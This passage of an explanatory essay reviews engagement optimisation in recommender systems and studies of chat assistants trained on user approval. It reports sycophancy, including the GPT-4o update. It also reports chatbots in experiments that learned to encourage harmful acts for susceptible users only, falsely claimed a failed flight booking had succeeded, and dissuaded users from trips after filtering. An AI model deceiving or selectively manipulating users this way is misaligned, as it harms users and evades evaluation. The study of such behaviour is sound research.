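Three papers from 2026 show how companies have continued this work. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes changes at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) presents a new ranking system at Netflix. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The table gives the signal each company added, the test and the main results compared with the existing system.

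| Company | Added signal | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | Downloads and screenshots later in the session | 1.5% of traffic, 3–4 weeks | Successful sessions +0.36%, time in app +0.10% |
| Pinterest | Penalty for Pins that people open and quickly leave | One month | Successful sessions +0.16%, time in app +0.35% |
| Pinterest | Engagement with an unfamiliar kind of Pin | 1.5% of traffic, 3–4 weeks | Successful sessions +0.1%, people with two or more uses for the app +0.18% |
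| Netflix | Estimates of which viewing leads to long-term benefits | About 10% of traffic, 4 weeks | Unnamed core measure +0.006% |
| Kuaishou | Answers to a question about satisfaction | 5.1% of traffic, 7 days, two settings | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1%, seven-day retention measure +0.04% in both |

Pinterest counts a session as successful if the user takes at least one action, such as searching, saving a Pin or opening one. These actions are still engagement, but they are more deliberate than scrolling.

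Wang and colleagues first looked for early signs that an occasional user would become a regular one. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of two weeks, and checked whether they used it on at least three days in each of the following two. About 4% did. Given one user who became a regular and one who did not, a statistical model could correctly identify the future regular about 65% to 70% of the time, based on their behaviour on the day between the two-week periods.

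Clicking on many Pins looked like a good sign until the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen. It then became a bad sign, as did light contact with many different topics. Saving Pins and following a chain of related ones remained good signs. The engineers call such a chain a "rabbit hole", without meaning it as a criticism.

Wang and colleagues also found that the median time to the next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. They acknowledge that these patterns are observational. For example, someone planning a wedding may save dozens of Pins, stay for an hour and return the same evening because of the wedding, but showing more wedding dresses to everyone else would not turn them into regular users.

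The A/B tests provide stronger evidence because they measure what happens when the ranking changes. Rewarding downloads, screenshots and saves later in a session also increased weekly active users by about 0.1%. Pinterest then added similar rewards elsewhere, and successful sessions rose by 0.15% for related Pins and by 0.14% for notifications.

The first version of the penalty for briefly opened Pins treated any Pin that a user closed within a second as a bad recommendation. Early results showed better overall figures for the home feed, but over a longer period less active users engaged less and were less likely to return. The change also drew activity away from other parts of the app. The engineers found that half a second was a better cut-off for less active users, and a second version that used it had positive results for both less active and more active users.

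Netflix's GenRec uses a large language model to rank the whole catalogue from a written summary of what a member has watched. Separate models estimate how strongly each kind of choice is associated with later outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue, and choices with stronger associations get more weight in training. For example, finishing a film counts for more if people usually return to the service after watching that kind of film. Other weights serve business aims, such as balancing films, games and live events.

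The reported gain of 0.006% would turn 100,000 into 100,006. It was statistically significant, and Li and colleagues consider it meaningful at Netflix's scale. But the test compared the whole new system with the whole old one, including a different model and different training data, so we cannot tell whether the long-term weights contributed anything. Like Pinterest's early signs, the weights are also based on associations, and a film may be popular with loyal members without making anyone loyal.

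### Asking users whether they were satisfied

Kuaishou's engineers asked users directly, using a small box below some videos that reads "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers can answer that they are satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The box appears only after they have watched for at least seven seconds or seen half the video.

The company shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer it less than 2% of the time. That gives fewer than 100 answers per million views, far less data than the company has on clicks and watch time. The engineers therefore train a separate part of the model on the answers alone. They then train the main ranking to put videos that satisfy people above videos that don't, using a technique adapted from a method for aligning language models with human preferences.

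In the test, satisfaction rose, and watch time rose by about half a percent. This suggests that the company could improve on the existing ranking for users without losing their attention. However, the test lasted just a week, and the company measured satisfaction with the same question it had used to train the model. Asking a different question at another time would better show whether people were happier with the app.

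The engineers checked whether the survey answers were valid by comparing them with engagement. Viewers who said they were satisfied with a video engaged with it more than they usually did with videos, and dissatisfied viewers engaged less, so people were unlikely to be tapping at random. But the survey only adds information when its answers differ from what engagement suggests, and the most useful answers come from people who watched to the end and wished they hadn't.

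Surveys can also mislead because of who answers them. Suppose 1,000 viewers are satisfied with a video and 1,000 are not. If 3% of the satisfied viewers answer but only 1% of the others, the company gets 30 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones. It will conclude that the video satisfies 75% of its viewers, when the true figure is 50%.

A standard correction gives more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. If frequent users answer three times as often as occasional users, each answer from an occasional user counts three times as much. The Kuaishou paper cites earlier work that corrected questionnaires this way. The correction works well if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. If annoyed viewers close the app instead, their opinions are missing from every group, and reweighting the other answers cannot recover them. Kuaishou also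 never surveys people who leave a video within a few seconds, although many of them presumably disliked it.

Kuaishou's engineers want an immediate reaction to the current video, which is a further problem when the concern is short-sightedness. A viewer can honestly tap "satisfied" under each of 80 videos and still wish the next morning that she had gone to bed after the tenth. Training on her answers could help the app find better videos, but it wouldn't train the app to stop recommending them.

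The company could ask about the whole evening instead, but it would then have one answer for 80 videos and would have to work out which videos had caused it. It could also ask about the future. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a ranking model also used people's stated intention to return. This measure covers more than the current video, but a user who craves donuts may sincerely intend to come back for another.

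### When people come back for the wrong reasons

Return visits are the closest thing many companies have to a long-term goal, and they are a sensible one when dissatisfied users leave. But people also come back out of habit or craving, and in the model described earlier, an app with a longer horizon learned to create the craving. A company that optimises for return visits will encourage these visits along with those from satisfied users, unless it can tell them apart.

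Suppose 1,000 people try a food app. With one ranking, 600 are still ordering after two months, and 550 of them are glad to be. With another, 700 are still ordering, but 300 of them would like to stop. A company that judges rankings by retention will choose the second, although it leaves 400 satisfied customers instead of 550.

Retention can also fall because a service worked, as with the user who had connected her headphones. Optimising over a longer period makes this worse if the reward counts only visits, because every extra month someone spends looking for a job or a partner then counts as a success.

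None of these studies of ads, notifications, podcasts, Pins, films and short videos reports a measure of wellbeing. Facebook's analysts and Kuaishou's engineers report on satisfaction, and the rest rely on what people did in the app. Almost all the results come from the companies' own employees, who have data that outsiders lack but also some reason to publish their successes. Pinterest, unusually, published an account of a first version that failed, probably because the second version worked.

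A company that wanted to know why people return could combine a ranking test with the self-set time limits from the Digital Addiction experiment. It would randomly assign users to the old ranking or a new one and let everyone choose limits in advance. If users of the new ranking came back more often and also set stricter limits, the company would have reason to suspect that the ranking had increased temptation. If they came back more often without setting stricter limits, satisfaction would be a more plausible explanation, though users who had not noticed their own habit would behave the same way.

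## Chat assistants trained on immediate approval

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, software that has learned to write from a very large collection of text. Developers then train it further on people's opinions of its replies. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate replies or pick the better of two, and the model learns to write replies that people rate highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, object that people mostly judge a reply as soon as they have read it, before they know what will happen to someone who follows any advice in it.

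In one of their examples, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and asks a shop's assistant about three models. None of them has it, but an assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. The exchange has the same parts as the food app:

| Food app | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|
| Donut | A false assurance that a television has 8K |
| Noodles | The truthful reply that none of them does |
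| State | What the customer believes about the televisions, and how far she trusts the assistant |
| Reward | Her rating at the end of the chat |
| Later cost | The wrong television arrives, and she has to send it back |

Unlike a user who orders a donut, the customer does not know what she is getting. The false assurance changes what she expects from her purchase, and her rating depends on that expectation, so a more exaggerated reply can earn a better rating. Giving more weight to later messages in the chat would not help, because those messages also come before the delivery.

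### Rating advice after its outcome

Liang and colleagues propose that people should rate advice only after they have seen its result. Letting real customers suffer from bad advice would be slow and ethically doubtful, so the researchers simulate the result:

1. The assistant gives its advice, and a real or simulated customer decides whether to buy.
2. A second language model, the world model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement.
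3. The rater sees this outcome and then rates the assistant.
4. The assistant learns from these ratings in the same way as from ordinary ones.

The world model must not take the assistant's claims into account. Suppose a shop's description doesn't give a television's resolution, and 20% of similar televisions have 8K. Buying the television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. A confident reply makes her 90% sure that it has 8K, so she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. The true expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, she buys nothing and gets 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the confident reply, while ratings based on simulated outcomes favour the honest one.

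The world model can be wrong. If it put the chance of 8K at 60%, the purchase would seem to be worth 0.2, and training would encourage bad advice. But while the assistant can inflate the customer's expectations by sounding more confident, it could not increase the world model's error that way.

The researchers tested the method on advice about products, restaurants and courses. A language model simulated the customer and the rater, and also served as the world model. The researchers scored the utility of each decision: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement, and, for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When they trained the shopping assistant on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose steadily but utility fell below zero. Both rose when they trained it on hindsight ratings.

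They then tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 people, with half using each. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant questions and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant immediately, and again after the buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
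|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the two assistants. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, first ratings had no detectable correlation with utility.

The experiment is good evidence that people can approve of advice that serves them badly. But the researchers had told participants what they needed, and the assistants' answers were prepared in advance. The harm came from false information rather than weakness of will, since nobody was tempted by a television they would later regret wanting. It is also easy to check whether a television has 8K, but if someone asks whether to leave her job, a world model would have to simulate years of her life. Liang and colleagues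 acknowledge that such cases will need more elaborate methods.

### Learning which users to mislead

Companies can also train assistants on ratings from their own users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, which cost much less than ratings from paid workers. However, users may reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversation, whereas an assistant usually has no information about a paid rater.

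Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might do with this information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took small language models that had already had safety training and trained them on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapist-like chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging them, and the others for giving sound advice.

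Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and advise everyone else properly. It identified the 2% from background descriptions, which portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

Such behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with those users, so an average over the sample would hardly change. The model trained with this share of susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

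In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

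The chatbots learned all this from conversations of only one or two steps. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not make them much more harmful. Williams and colleagues suggest that real users' short-sightedness could produce similar feedback, because people may approve of a reply long before its harm appears. But as in the earlier simulations of recommenders, the researchers built in the weakness that the training exploited, so the results do not show how many real users would respond this way.

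### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder problem appeared in a real product five months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update changed several things, including memory and how recent the training data were, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

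Before the release, the model had done well in most automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not specifically checking for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

It then monitored early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

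This episode is the clearest public case of a company blaming short-term approval for an assistant's bad behaviour. It does not isolate the effect of short-term approval, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, so a longer A/B test was not the only possible remedy. Asking testers to look for flattery might have caught it before the release. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if its A/B tests look good.

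In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product often means it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but gave no method or results.

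Anthropic has measured how often its assistant Claude flatters users in real conversations. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, which the company described as exceptions. These figures describe only Claude's replies, and a company would have to follow users for some time to learn whether the advice helped them.

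### What flattery does to a quarrel

Experiments with real users help fill this gap. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. When given posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

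Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in *Science*. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering assistant or one that endorsed their actions less readily. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering assistant felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated their assistant's replies about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

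Hindsight ratings might not solve this problem. A customer finds out that her television lacks 8K, but someone who never apologises doesn't find out how her friend would have responded. Not apologising also harms the friend, whom nobody asks to rate the assistant.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of a single conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied repeated use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version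 and either emotional or political topics.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had grown a little tired of the warm versions and had begun to like the cold ones more. A developer who compared them after one conversation would therefore have seen almost three times the advantage that remained after a month. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

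However, people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average. Sadness increased over the month, slightly faster with the warm versions. People with a warm version also finished the study with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. In a separate study with 1,506 people, a single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

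Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The results resemble the earlier model of a user who craves donuts, because people wanted more of something they had come to enjoy less. But much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the assistant, and people who say they intend to seek companionship may not do so.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. That is below the 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, since wanting increased for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern.

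The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics, though they were no worse off than people in the single-conversation study.

The moderately warm version produced the most engagement and attachment, while the warmest put some people off. Training on immediate approval would therefore not keep making an assistant warmer. But Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that had the greatest effect.

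### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery rather than warmth in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The neutral assistant offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, so the researchers could separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism.

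People consistently felt better after talking to the flattering assistant than to the neutral one, and found it more helpful and understanding. Those in the flattering group still generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the assistant, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people. Emotional wellbeing did not differ between the groups.

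These effects are small, and they might be smaller still in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose topics where agreement could do harm. The fall in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, though they had planned in advance to measure it. But many people will use these assistants for much longer than three weeks, and the study cannot show whether the effects would grow or level off.

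The researchers also let another 500 people try all three kinds of assistant, without labels, and choose which one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it was easy to talk to and understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice. Each trial lasted only three exchanges, so the choice measured much the same immediate appeal as a thumbs-up rating.

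### Where an assistant differs from a feed

A user can tell an assistant what she wants, whereas a feed has to infer it from her clicks. Before describing her plan to open a restaurant, she can ask the assistant to look for flaws and ignore any later request for reassurance. This helps only if she foresees that she will want reassurance, and if the assistant still follows her first instruction when she asks for it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from people's choices that offering a choice of styles will probably not be enough. However, their participants chose in the middle of discussing a personal problem, and might have chosen differently for a conversation the following week.

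The television customer can also ask the assistant where it found the television's resolution, then check the manufacturer's page. An explanation that she cannot check is much less useful, because the assistant may have learned to give explanations that people approve of. When Williams and colleagues had their therapist-like chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user.

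The business model may differ too. If users pay a fixed monthly fee, an extra hour of conversation brings in no more money and uses more computing time. OpenAI argues that this aligns its interests with its users', since people will keep subscribing if ChatGPT really helps them. That is plausible when users can see the results of the advice, because a customer who gets the wrong television has a reason to cancel. But someone who loses a friend may never connect the loss with the assistant that told her she was right. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the flattering assistant, so subscriptions could also reward flattery.

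Companies can also earn money from chat assistants through shopping and advertising, as well as subscriptions. OpenAI says in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that it has extended ChatGPT to shopping, and that advertising can be valuable when people are close to a decision, provided it is clearly labelled and useful. If a shop pays for each sale, the company earns its money before the customer has used the product.
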